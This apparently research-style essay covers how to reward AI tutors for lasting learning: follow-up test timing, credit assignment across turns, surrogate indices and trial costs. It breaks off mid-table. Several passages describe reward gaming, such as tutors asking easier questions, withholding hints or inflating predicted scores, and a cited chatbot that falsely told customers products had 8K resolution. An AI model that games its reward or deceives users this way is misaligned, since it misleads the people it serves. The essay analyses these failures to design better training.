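Tandem training rewards intelligibility, which West and colleagues define as the weaker model's ability to take over part of a solution without spoiling it. It doesn't reward learning, because the weaker model is frozen and never has to solve a problem alone. The easiest way for the stronger model to succeed is to write in a way the weaker model can already follow. When the weaker model worked in German or Bulgarian, for example, the stronger model switched to that language. The stronger model can also keep doing the difficult steps itself, as long as it does them plainly. A person working with such an assistant might therefore find it easy to follow without getting better at mathematics.

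To reward learning, a developer could have the assistant stop helping at a random point in a problem and let the user finish it alone, then score how well the user solves a new problem without help. Users who can't count on help with the next task may pay more attention to the current one, as the word-list experiment by Magen and Tomer-Offen suggests. The randomness also lets the developer fairly compare users who kept the help with users who lost it. But some people will lose help just when they need it most, so this schedule suits practice better than real work.

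### How many tasks an episode needs

Under all of these schedules, an assistant can gain reward by stepping back only if the episode lasts long enough to include the benefit. In a shorter episode, the assistant may learn not to step back. The largest Eduardo tutor's prompts to work independently, for example, fell to 0.0% of its teaching moves. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefit of such prompts appears over several problems, whereas an Eduardo episode covers a single problem, with at most 22 messages.

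This is probably consistent with their finding that a behaviour tends to survive training if it doesn't lower the tutor's reward. A prompt to work alone probably does lower it, because it uses up a turn in which the tutor could have drawn out a step for the learner to reuse on the test. Guiding questions, which do draw out such steps, rose from 23.2% to 41.4% of the tutor's moves. The learner also gets no help on the test whatever the tutor has done, so the tutor gains little by withdrawing some help earlier.

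Fading therefore requires an episode of at least three tasks: an assisted problem, a task on which the tutor could help but can choose to hold back, and an unaided test. The score on the test must count towards the reward.

Three tasks may not be enough if the reward also counts success on the earlier ones. If withholding help lowers success on the current task by c and raises it by g on each later task, then with equal weights it increases the total reward only if more than c/g tasks remain. For example, if it lowers success by 20 percentage points now and raises it by 10 on each later task, at least three tasks must remain. The developer could instead give the final task more than twice the weight of the current one.

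Longer episodes make it harder to tell which messages helped, for example when all 66 messages from three 22-message problems share one reward. If the simulated learner is frozen, the text it writes also has to carry over from one problem to the next. If the learners are people, the developer has to follow the same user across tasks, which ordinary tutoring records don't always allow. *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026) could examine support only within single problems, because its data didn't identify the students.

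## How long to wait before testing

Most of the follow-up tests described so far came within minutes of the help. Testing that soon is convenient because the reward is available immediately, but some kinds of help that work well when users are tested after a few minutes work badly when they are tested after a week. The delay before the test therefore affects which kinds of help become more common during training.

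### Reading again and recalling

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, asked 120 undergraduates to study two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember from the other, with no feedback. The final test, which again asked for everything they remembered, came five minutes, two days or a week later, depending on the student's group.

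| Final test | Read again | Recalled from memory | Method with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% | Reading again |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% | Recalling |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% | Recalling |

A tutor can offer something close to rereading by explaining the passage again, or something close to recall by asking the user to close it and say what they remember. With GRPO, a test five minutes later would give the repeated explanation a positive advantage and the request to recall a negative one. A test two days later would reverse the signs, even though the tutor and the user had done the same things.

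The experiment doesn't show when the ranking of the two methods reverses between five minutes and two days. Based on the results at those two times, it would reverse after about 14 hours if the gap between the methods changed linearly with time, but after about 34 minutes if the gap changed with the logarithm of time. Rewarding scores on a test at the end of the school day could therefore favor either method.

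In a second experiment, 180 students each studied one passage over four periods, with different mixtures of reading and recall.

| Method | After 5 minutes | After 1 week | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read four times | 83% | 40% | 61.5% |
| Read three times, recalled once | 78% | 56% | 67% |
| Read once, recalled three times | 71% | 61% | 66% |

The group that only read scored highest on the five-minute test, and the group that did the most recall scored highest on the one-week test. The mixture in the middle row has the highest average across the two tests, though it comes first on neither. It stays ahead if the one-week test gets between about 24% and 58% of the weight. The exact range means little, because the five-point difference at one week between one recall period and three could easily be due to chance. The 21-point difference between no recall periods and three is unlikely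 to be due to chance, but the groups didn't study for equal times, because recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods only five.

Before the final test, students rated how well they would remember the passage in a week. Those who had only read it gave the highest ratings but remembered the least. They averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for students who had recalled the passage once and 4.0 for those who had recalled it three times. A reward based on users' ratings at the end of a session could therefore have the same flaw as a reward based on a five-minute test.

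These students were remembering facts from a page, which is easier to measure than solving a new problem. Mathematics practice offers a closer comparison.

### Practising one type of problem at a time

Most mathematics textbooks follow a lesson with problems of the kind it has just taught. *The shuffling of mathematics problems improves learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) compared this arrangement with shuffled practice. According to the website Psychology in Action, students learned to find the volumes of four obscure geometric figures, practising either one figure at a time or all four mixed together, in two sessions a week apart.

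In a study by Rohrer and Taylor, students who practised one figure at a time did substantially better during practice than those who practised a mix, as Glessmer (2015) recounts in a blog post on teaching. On a test a week later, Rohrer and Taylor found performance "vastly superior" after mixed practice. Rewarding an AI assistant for users' success during practice would therefore favour giving them blocks of similar problems, while rewarding it for their results on the later test would favour mixing the problems.

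The delay may not explain all of this reversal. A student working through a block already knows which formula to use, but on a test covering all four figures, the student has to choose. Mixed practice trains that choice, so it might have led to higher scores on an immediate test too. The experiment is strong evidence against rewarding practice scores, but weaker evidence about how long to wait.

Mixed practice has also worked well in schools. The Learning Scientists' *Interleaving* (2021) describes an experiment in which students scored 72% on problem types they had practised mixed together and 38% on those they had practised in blocks. Notes by Andy Matuschak summarise a larger trial by Rohrer and colleagues of 787 students in 54 classes, in which mixed practice raised test scores by 0.83 standard deviations (95% interval 0.68 to 0.97). Mixing also spreads each type of problem over more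 days, so some of the benefit probably comes from the spacing.

A test after one week can be too early to show the benefit of spacing out practice. Psychology in Action describes an earlier experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which people did ten practice problems in one session or five in each of two sessions. The groups didn't differ significantly after one week, but after four weeks those with two sessions did much better. A developer who tested only at one week would have had no reason to make an assistant space out its exercises. Yet in another experiment in their 2007 paper, Rohrer and Taylor found a large benefit of spacing after one week, so no single delay seems to suit even this one technique.

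### Grades now and grades in the next course

The Air Force Academy study described earlier found that teachers who prepare students well for one exam can leave them worse prepared for later courses. Carrell and West also found that, in mathematics and science, students of professors with a higher academic rank, more teaching experience or the highest degree in their field tended to score lower in the current course but higher in later ones. If the academy had hired and promoted people on end-of-course scores, it would have tended to favour its less experienced teachers.

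The academy is an unusually good place to look for such effects because the follow-on courses in Carrell and West's data were mandatory. Elsewhere, students who learned little in calculus might have avoided engineering and so been missing from the later scores.

The result also shows why a developer can't justify an early test just by showing that early and late scores are correlated. Students who do well in introductory calculus presumably tend to do well in later courses too, because some students are stronger than others. But the professors who raised the early scores most still tended to lower the later ones. For training, the two tests need to rank *kinds of help* in the same order, and a correlation between students' scores doesn't show whether they do.

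### An AI tutor and a test one week later

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few trials of an AI tutor with a delayed test. In March 2026, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent a class period on NUMI, a mathematics platform. The platform randomly assigned each student one of two topics and either an AI tutor or worked solutions alone. The tutor gave first-step hints and, after mistakes, led students through the solution.

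Half the students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a "mastery" rule. The others could move on more freely. About a week later, students took a four-question test in class, with two questions on the topic they had practised and two on the other topic.

Among students without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, from about 30%. Some of that increase is automatic, since the other students could stop before they reached a streak. A week later, the rule had no detectable effect on the gap between practised and unpractised topics (an estimated −0.01 questions, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to +0.06). Since practice without the rule or the AI tutor produced a gap of only 0.11 questions, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But a reward for three correct answers in a row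 would have shown a very large benefit.

The AI tutor's apparent value also depended on the measure. These figures are for students who followed the mastery rule, and the first three rows concern the first exercise they practised.

| Measure | Effect of adding the AI tutor | A reward would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed in practice | 2.9 fewer | No AI tutor |
| Next attempt correct after a mistake | 8.5 points higher | AI tutor |
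| Practised question, one week later | 3.1 points higher | AI tutor, probably |
| Matching unpractised question, one week later | About zero | Neither |

A week later, 40.2% of students with the AI tutor answered the practised question correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without it (P = 0.065). Oreopoulos and colleagues call this difference suggestive and note that it is close in size to the benefit of practising at all. They emphasised the first exercise because nearly everyone reached it, but its result is still only one of many.

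The trial also offers some evidence that the AI tutor worked better with the mastery rule than without it. The tutor's effect on the two practised questions together was 0.085 questions larger with the rule, a statistically significant difference. But its effect on the two unpractised questions was also 0.046 questions larger, even though the tutor had taught nothing about that topic. The gap between these two increases is 0.04 questions, which could easily be due to chance. In FutureEd's *From the Field*, Oreopoulos cautiously describes the study as offering "at least some hints" of value compared with no AI.

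Such trials are rare. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* classified 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Of these, 34 reported some later result for a learner or a task. Ten of the 34 measured human learning, and only the trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues met the survey's criterion for transfer or delayed retention. The survey warns against treating these numbers as failure rates, since many of the 88 studies examined simulated students or automatic judges and never claimed to show that anyone had learned.

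One in 88 probably understates the wider evidence a little. The set doesn't include the school study by Kreijkes and colleagues, who tested pupils after three days, or the LearnLM trial, which used questions from the next topic. The criterion is also strict, so a five-month high-school trial counts only as evidence of a learning gain, even though students did better on unaided final exams when an AI tutor adapted the sequence of their exercises. Even so, developers have very little data on which kinds of AI help have lasting effects.

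### What a longer wait costs

Forgetting lowers everyone's scores, but for a while it can make differences between methods easier to see. In Roediger and Karpicke's first experiment, the gap between rereading and recall was six points after five minutes and 14 points after both two days and a week. But the gap has to close again if people eventually forget nearly everything. In Tennessee, a class period of practice without the rule or the tutor raised scores by only about five percentage points per question a week later. The difference between two competent tutors is likely to be even smaller, so a developer needs many users to detect it.

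A longer wait also gives users more time to learn from other sources. If the developer assigns assistants at random, most of this learning adds noise without favouring either assistant. But it biases the comparison when it depends on the help users received. For example, users who learned little from a poor assistant may hire a tutor before their exam, and a late test would make that assistant look harmless. Oreopoulos and colleagues could remove some outside influences by comparing practised and unpractised topics, but this can't correct for students who revise at home only the topic they found hard.

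Many users will never take the later test. About 10% of the Tennessee students missed theirs, even though it took place in class, and an assistant used at home would probably lose a far larger share. Suppose half of an assistant's users could solve the test problem, and 60% of that half return to take it, compared with 20% of the other half. Then 75% of the returning users succeed, while counting everyone who doesn't return as a failure gives a success rate of 30%. The true figure is 50%, but a developer who sees only the returning users can't work that out without knowing why the others left.

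Late results also describe an old version of the assistant. With a one-week wait before each update, the 100 or so updates in a training run by Macina and colleagues would take nearly two years. A developer can avoid the wait by holding new sessions every day and training on last week's results, but the assistant will have changed since those sessions. One correction is to weight each old response by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it:

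$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio is a product over all the tokens, so small changes compound. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 300 tokens, the ratio is about 20, and that one response counts as much as 20 ordinary ones. Developers can cap the ratio to prevent this, but then the correction is incomplete. The results of a one-month test may therefore mostly penalise habits the assistant no longer has. A long gap also makes it harder to work out which message led to the result.

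### Choosing the dates

A sensible starting point is to test users when they will need the ability, such as on Friday for a student with an exam that day. Someone who has to remember a passage for only the next five minutes is better off rereading it, and an assistant that insists on a memory exercise wastes their time. A person learning to program has no such date, so a developer might test after one week and after one month, and compare the results.

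Testing the same person early and again later creates a problem because people learn from taking a test. The early test could raise the later score, and it might help most where the assistant had done least to make the user recall anything. The difference between a good assistant and a poor one would then appear smaller. Roediger and Karpicke avoided this by giving each student only one final test.

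A developer can do the same while rewarding several dates by giving each date a weight, as a fading schedule does with tasks. If the weights are 0.2 for a test on the same day, 0.6 for one week and 0.2 for one month, the developer can randomly assign 20%, 60% and 20% of users to those dates, with one test each. The average score then estimates the same reward as testing everyone three times, without giving users the extra practice. It helps to compare each score with the average for its own date, since otherwise a session may look good only because its test came early. The developer also has to decide what the weights are for, because averaging two dates may select a compromise that isn't the best choice for either, as the second recall experiment shows.

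If later tests are too slow or too expensive for training, an early test can sometimes stand in for them. To check this, the developer could try several styles of help on randomly chosen users, test some of those users early and others late, and see whether the early and late results rank the styles in the same order. The developer needs to repeat the check during training, because the assistant may start to help in ways the original comparison didn't cover. If the rankings disagree, the developer should use the late test to choose which style to reward. The early test is still useful for catching wrong explanations before another week of users receives them.

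## Tracing a late result back to the help that caused it

No matter when the follow-up test takes place, it gives the developer one score for a whole session or even several weeks of sessions. Credit assignment means working out which parts of the help to reward based on that score.

A student thinks that a £100 coat marked down by 20% and then up by 20% costs £100 again. The assistant helps over ten turns. It greets the student, restates the problem, checks some arithmetic and praises an attempt. In the sixth turn it asks, "20% of which price?", and the student realises that the second 20% applies to £80, so the coat costs £96. On Friday the student solves a similar problem about a train fare without help, and the developer records a 1 for success. Only the sixth turn made a difference, but the developer can't tell that from the 1.

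Ideally, the developer would know how much each turn changed the student's chances. If h_t is the conversation before turn t, u_t is the assistant's message and Y is Friday's score, the turn's own advantage is

$$A_t = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t, u_t] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t]$$

A message's advantage is the average score after that message, minus the average over all the messages the assistant might have sent at that point. Suppose the question raises the student's chance of passing from 40% to 70%, and the assistant asks it in half of its sessions. The average chance is then 55%, so asking the question has an advantage of +0.15. The other nine turns have an advantage of zero.

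### One score shared by ten turns

Few training methods try to measure this. For example, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward the full conversation, not individual turns, and GRPO then gives every turn the advantage of the whole session. In a large group of sessions about the coat, every turn gets about +0.90 if the student passes and about −1.11 if the student fails. So the greeting gets +0.90 whenever the student passes, and the useful question gets −1.11 in the 30% of its sessions where the student fails anyway.

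The question still averages +0.30 and the greeting averages zero, so training moves in the right direction. But it moves slowly, because the update from one session with T turns is

$$\hat{g} = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid h_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the change to the model's parameters that would make one turn more likely. Only the sixth term is useful on average, and the other nine push the model in roughly random directions. If those pushes are unrelated and about equally large, the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of turns, T, while the useful part stays the same. For the same precision, a ten-turn session then needs about ten times as many repetitions as a one-turn session, and a month of help with 100 turns needs about 100 times as many. This is a rough rule, since a long conversation may well contain several useful turns.

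Combining several goals in the final score causes a separate problem. *PEARL* (2026), which trains tutors that teach by asking questions, warns that averaging the goals can make training unstable and let those with the most variable scores dominate. Its method first puts the goals on comparable scales, which helps to balance them but doesn't identify which turn was useful. *PEARL* also penalises the number of turns to discourage needlessly long dialogues. This should reduce the noise a little, though a struggling student may need the extra turns.

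### Weeks of other learning

The longer the developer waits to test a student, the more other events affect the score. Suppose the useful question raises a later test score by 3 points out of 100. The scores of otherwise similar students have a standard deviation of 10 points straight after the session and 20 points a month later, because some have had good lessons in between and others have been ill. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 90 sessions with the question and 90 without if the test is immediate, but about 360 of each if it is a month later. If the effect has also faded to 1.5 points by then, the developer needs about 1,400 of each.

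The developer can remove some of this noise by predicting each student's score from facts fixed before the session, such as earlier marks, and subtracting the prediction. If the prediction explains half the variance, half as many sessions give the same precision. Like subtracting an earlier test score, this leaves the ranking of different kinds of help unchanged.

Subtracting the effect of what happens after the session is riskier. If the question about the coat made the student curious enough to do ten more problems at home, that practice is part of the question's effect, and a developer who corrects for homework would give the question too little credit.

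### Spreading the late reward over the steps

Another approach is to divide the final reward among the steps before training on it. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, trained a separate neural network to do this. At each step the network receives the situation s and the action a and outputs a share f(s, a) of the reward. Its training makes the shares add up to the final reward R by minimising

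$$\Big(R - \sum_{t} f(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

The learning program then treats each share as an immediate reward. Sessions about the coat that contain the question score 0.30 higher on average. With enough sessions to train on, the network could fit that difference only by giving the question a larger share. Giving greetings a larger share wouldn't help, because they appear in good and bad sessions alike.

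On a small grid where some squares carried a reward and others a penalty, a standard learning algorithm did no better than chance when it received only the total at the end. With the inferred shares, it did as well as with the true reward for each square. The shares beat a single late reward in 32 of 40 Atari video games, but matched or beat the true step-by-step rewards in only eight. The network also needs a fair amount of data. In a version of the grid task that used only stored random play, finding the best policy took about 150 episodes with the inferred shares, compared with 10 with the true rewards. Sanz Ausin and colleagues also tested the method on hospital records of sepsis treatment, but not on students.

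Each square on the grid had a fixed reward, so a correct division existed, but a lesson may not have one. If a question and a worked example only help together, no division of credit between them is right. The network also can't separate things that always occur together. If the assistant says "Exactly!" whenever the question has worked, the shares add up just as well when "Exactly!" gets all the credit, and success is easy to predict by then because the student's own message already shows the right idea. A learning algorithm that adds up the rewards from later steps would pass this credit back to the question. One that rewards each turn only with its own share would train the assistant to say "Exactly!" more often.

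### Rewarding the student's next answer

A developer can avoid the long wait by rewarding each turn for what the student does next. Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, do this in three steps:

1. At each point in a dialogue, they collect several possible tutor messages from human tutors and from language models of different sizes and styles.
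2. A trained model of students predicts whether each message would lead to a correct reply. GPT-4o separately judges whether the message follows good teaching principles.
3. They train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of good and poor messages. The method, Direct Preference Optimization, makes the better message in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Both messages in a pair follow the same conversation, so the earlier turns can't explain the difference between them. If the pair came from turn six of the coat session, the greeting would get no credit. The trained tutor made a correct next reply from the student significantly more likely, and it taught about as well as the much larger GPT-4o. Scarlatos and colleagues say work with real students is still highly important.

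A student's correct next reply can be a poor measure of learning. Almost anyone would correctly answer "What is 100 minus 20?", while "20% of which price?" might get a correct answer from only half the students but teach them much more. The judge of teaching quality presumably stops the tutor from asking only trivial questions, but then the result depends on how well the judge can distinguish a small useful step from a trivial one.

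In the Tennessee trial, the AI tutor made students more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a mistake, but any benefit a week later was much smaller.

### Choosing kinds of move instead of words

In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) simplify the problem by giving the learning program fewer things to credit for a late result. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, answers a list of questions about the conversation so far, such as whether the student has gone off topic. These answers, together with measures from models built for classroom talk, form a list of 25 numbers that describes the student's state. The policy then chooses one of four moves (instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question), and Claude writes a message to carry it out.

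The training data were 3,000 conversations that Claude had written about a single problem on average speed. A conversation earned +1 if the student solved the problem within 20 turns and −1 otherwise. The researchers estimated the value Q of each move in each state by making it consistent with the value of what came next:

$$Q(s_n, a_n) \approx r_n + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{n+1}, a)$$

Here r is the immediate reward, which is usually zero, and γ is a discount on later rewards. This rule moves credit back one step at a time. States that often come just before a solution get a high value first, then the moves that lead to those states do. In the coat example, the value of the conversation would jump when the student replies to the sixth turn and stay roughly level after that, so the sixth turn would get the credit.

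The researchers then looked for 500 cases where a different move seemed likely to do better than the usual one. They generated five new conversations from each and trained again on the enlarged set. In tests with a simulated student, this tutor had the highest success rate of the seven they compared, well above that of a tutor using only a prompt.

That comparison probably overstates the trained tutor's advantage. The published prompt for the prompt-only tutor forbids giving the solution, while the prompt that turns the trained tutor's chosen move into a message does not. A fairer comparison is with a tutor that used the same message prompt but copied the most common moves in the data. The trained tutor also beat that one, so learning which move to make seems to have helped.

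On seven new problems, though, the method showed no significant advantage over prompting. Nam and colleagues count a success when the student solves the practised problem during the conversation, while the tutor can still help. To reward later independent success, a developer would have to use a follow-up test instead, and would then have far fewer results to train on.

The method's strength is that it counts thousands of different messages as the same few moves, so each conversation provides evidence about all of them. This is also its main limitation, because "20% of which price?" and "Shall we carry on?" both count as asking a question and would get the same credit in the same state.

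Moves may work best when they are larger than a sentence. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* reports that the five-month high-school trial from the previous section, which improved unaided exam results, used reinforcement learning to choose practice exercises and adapt their difficulty. A course has far fewer possible exercises than possible wordings, and many students get the same exercises.

### Playing the conversation forward

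With a simulated learner, a developer can estimate the value of a turn directly. To evaluate turn six, for example, a program stops the conversation just before it, inserts one possible message, has the tutor and simulated learner finish the session several times, and averages the test scores. It then repeats the process with another message. According to the survey, *Beyond Pedagogical Principles* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such continuations to estimate how much individual turns contribute, then uses the results to train a tutor on pairs of better and worse messages.

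This method comes closest to the definition of a turn's own advantage, because everything before the turn is identical. It can also credit a message whose benefit appears several turns later, which a prediction of the next answer would miss.

This method requires many continuations. With 16 per message and pass rates of 70% and 40%, the standard error of the difference is about 17 percentage points, so even a 30-point effect would be hard to distinguish from luck. Testing four possible messages at each of ten turns this way would take 640 continuations for a single session. A typical training run with Eduardo, the recipe described earlier, has 16 conversations on each of 16 problems at each of 100 steps, or 25,600 in total. That many continuations would cover only 40 sessions, though continuations are shorter than full conversations. A developer could run far fewer by testing only turns where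 the possible messages differ in substance.

No one can return a real student to the state they were in at turn six, so the method uses a simulated learner. It works only if that learner responds to a good question as a person would and, for a test a month later, also forgets as people do.

### Simulating the outcome before asking for a rating

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep user ratings but change what the rater knows. The user talks to the assistant and then makes a decision. A language model simulates what happens next, and the rater judges the assistant after seeing the simulated outcome.

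The tests used chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot can see the features of three products but the customer can't. The customer scores 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature they need. When ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' average score fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. When raters saw the simulated outcome first, satisfaction and the customers' score rose together. Language models played the customers and raters in training, but a study with real people also found better results and higher satisfaction with the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes.

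A developer could do something similar for learning by simulating the student's attempt at Friday's problem and showing it to the rater before asking whether the session was helpful. This might correct many students' overconfidence at the end of a session.

The main safeguard in the shopping test, however, doesn't carry over to teaching. Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the simulator can predict how the purchase turns out without using the conversation, and the chatbot gains nothing by making the product sound better than it is. But what a student can do on Friday depends partly on what the assistant said, so the simulator has to use the conversation to predict it. An assistant could then learn to write lessons that raise the predicted result more than the real one.

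The rating also still covers a whole interaction. It arrives sooner than Friday's score, but it doesn't single out the sixth turn any better.

### Predicting the late result from early measurements

Economists have a similar problem when they evaluate job-training programmes, because the result they care about may be many years of earnings. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) combines several early measurements S, called surrogates, into a prediction of the late result Y. For a tutor, S might include an unaided test on the same day, the time the student took and how many hints they needed. The developer uses past users for whom both S and Y are known to learn how to predict Y from S. The developer then predicts Y for new users, and the difference in average predicted Y between two kinds of help estimates the late effect.

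The estimate is only right if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, \text{kind of help}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S]$$

The help must affect the later outcome, Y, only through the early measurements, S (the surrogates), so two groups of users with the same S must do equally well later, whichever help they had. The relationship between S and Y must also be the same for new users as for past ones.

Roediger and Karpicke's experiments show how this can fail. If the only surrogate is a test after five minutes, the index would predict the best results for the students who read the passage four times, because students who do well on that test presumably also tend to do well a week later. But a week later they did worst, because recalling the passage helped later memory in a way the five-minute test didn't measure. Adding the number of times a student had recalled the passage might fix the index, but the developer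 would have to know that it mattered.

The method is less reliable for training than for evaluation, because an assistant trained on the index changes in response to it, while a job-training programme does not. If the index counts hints, the assistant can raise its score by giving fewer hints, even to students who need them. The relationship learned from past users then no longer holds, and the developer has to collect late results again to discover this.

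If the developer can compute an index during a session, it can also be used to estimate how much each turn contributed. The estimate is the change in the predicted late result from before the turn to after the student's reply. In the coat session, the prediction should rise at the sixth turn, provided the surrogates capture what the student has just understood.

### Early signals and late ones

The signals in these methods differ mainly in when they arrive and in how an assistant could raise them cheaply.

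| Signal | When the developer has it | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted correctness of the next answer | After each turn | Ask easier questions |
| Practised problem solved in the session | At the end of the session | Supply most of the steps |
| Index of early measurements | The same day | Coach whatever the index measures |
| New problem solved alone weeks later | Weeks later | Coach for the expected test |

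*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* concludes that a trade-off remains between frequent early rewards, which are easy for a model to learn from but also easy to game, and late results, which measure the user's learning more closely but are noisy.

Which test is better depends on how much data the developer has. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for an early test and 20 for a late one, as before, and the early test misjudges the difference between two styles of help by 3 points. With fewer than about 67 users per style, the early test has the smaller typical error because the late one is noisier. With more users, the late test is better, because more data reduces the noise in both tests but not the early test's 3-point error.

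That calculation treats the error as fixed, which is optimistic. Training reinforces whatever raises the early signal, even when it does nothing for the late one, so the error tends to grow over time. It seems sensible to use early signals to distribute credit among turns, and late tests to check periodically that the trained assistant still improves what users can do alone.

### Randomising single teaching moves

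Most trials with real students randomise a whole tutor. The Tennessee tutor gave first-step hints and also led students through solutions after mistakes, so the trial can't show which of the two helped. To find the effect of one kind of help, the developer has to randomise it separately.

Say the assistant reaches a point where a good teacher might either ask a question or explain. A program tosses a coin, the assistant makes the chosen move, and the session continues normally. If Z is 1 for a question and 0 for an explanation, and p is the probability of a question at that point, the estimated effect on the later score over N sessions is

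$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \frac{Z_i Y_i}{p_i} - \frac{(1 - Z_i)\, Y_i}{1 - p_i} \right)$$

Dividing by the probabilities corrects for moves that the program chose more often. With a fair coin, the result is close to the average score after questions minus the average score after explanations. Other learning still adds noise, but the coin toss keeps it from favouring either move on average. Stored conversations don't have this advantage if human tutors chose the moves, since the tutors may have asked questions mainly when a student seemed close to the answer.

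Language models already generate their messages partly at random, so their records contain some of this randomisation. At any point, the developer can sample 20 alternative messages and use the share that are questions as an estimate of p. But if the assistant would almost always explain at that point, the records contain few questions to compare. A deliberate coin toss makes both questions and explanations occur often enough for the comparison.

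The same sessions can test many decisions. If a fair coin decides each of ten choices in 2,000 sessions, each comparison has about 1,000 students on either side, and a pass-or-fail test could detect a difference of roughly five percentage points. But even if none of the ten choices matters, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

Each estimate also includes the effect of whatever the assistant does next. Asking a question may help only because the assistant follows a student's wrong answer with a good hint. If later training changes those hints, the old estimate may no longer hold. Two moves that help only together are even harder to detect, because the developer has to compare four groups of students (those who got both moves, only the first, only the second, or neither), with about 500 students in each instead of 1,000.

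## What follow-up tests with real people cost

In the coat example, a developer needed between 90 and 1,400 sessions of each kind to measure the effect of one good question. Those sample sizes make the effect only twice its standard error, which gives about an even chance of a statistically significant result. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance, which takes about twice as many sessions.

### How many people a comparison needs

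Suppose a developer randomly assigns people to two kinds of help and gives everyone one follow-up test. With n people in each group, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of √(2/n), in standard deviations of the test. For an 80% chance of significance at the 5% level, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to allow for bad luck. That gives

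$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of people.

| True difference d | People per group for an 80% chance of significance | Chance that the better help scores higher with 100 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64 | Over 99% |
| 0.20 | 400 | 92% |
| 0.15 | 711 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 64% |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 56% |

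Five months of better-chosen exercises produced a difference of about 0.15 in a Taipei trial described below. A single reply probably has a much smaller effect. If that effect is 0.02, comparing the reply with one alternative takes 80,000 people.

Training doesn't need a statistically significant result at every step, though. Updates only need to go in the right direction more often than not, since later ones can correct earlier ones. A developer who tests two tutors on 100 people each and keeps the one that scores higher will choose correctly 86% of the time if the difference is 0.15. For the single reply, the figure is 56%, which is close to chance. Requiring significance is therefore too strict for training when the differences are moderate, but single replies give very little signal by any standard.

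### Replacing Eduardo's learner with people

In a typical Eduardo run, Macina and colleagues used 25,600 conversations. The simulated learner made 16 test attempts after each one, for a total of 409,600.

If people took the learner's place, and each conversation and its test lasted half an hour, one run would take 12,800 hours. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) paid some of their online participants $12.72 an hour for *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At that rate, the run would cost about $163,000 before fees. A large AI company could easily afford this once, but Macina and colleagues report seven trained tutors, including three trained with part of the recipe left out, and developers usually go through some failed runs as well.

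The 12,800 hours would also yield much poorer data, because each person would make one test attempt instead of 16. Suppose the learner's chance of success averages 50% across conversations, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A single attempt, scored 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.25. The average of 16 attempts has a variance of about 0.053, most of which reflects real differences between conversations. Matching that precision with single attempts would take nearly five times as many people, or roughly 60,000 hours. Even this assumes that everyone starts out equally able, which is true of a frozen learner but not of people.

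Giving each person 16 attempts wouldn't solve the problem, because people, unlike the frozen model, remember their earlier attempts. Sixteen different variants at three minutes each would take 48 minutes, which is longer than the lesson. People would also learn from the early variants and tire of the later ones, so their scores would partly reflect the effect of the test itself.

A longer test can also leave less time for the help. Buçinca and colleagues gave each participant 33 questions in both of their experiments. In the second, they lengthened the tests before and after the help from six questions to nine each, to measure learning more reliably, and cut the assisted questions from 21 to 15. They suspect this gave people less chance to learn, which may be why they found no difference in learning between the policies in that experiment. Two or three test problems per person seems a reasonable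 compromise.

### Five months in Taipei

The largest trial so far to combine a chatbot tutor, reinforcement learning and a late exam taken without help took place in ten Taipei high schools in the first half of 2025. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's five-month introductory Python course, which had ten modules. Each module had lecture videos and a bank of 40 practice problems, and students typically had to solve 15 of them. All students could ask for help from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was instructed not to give direct answers.

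The researchers randomised only the order of the problems. Half the students got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose whether each next problem would be easy, medium, hard or very hard. Everyone had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems. In June the students sat a written exam at school with no digital devices, and outside graders marked it.

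| Students analysed | Number | Effect of adaptive choice (standard deviations) | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
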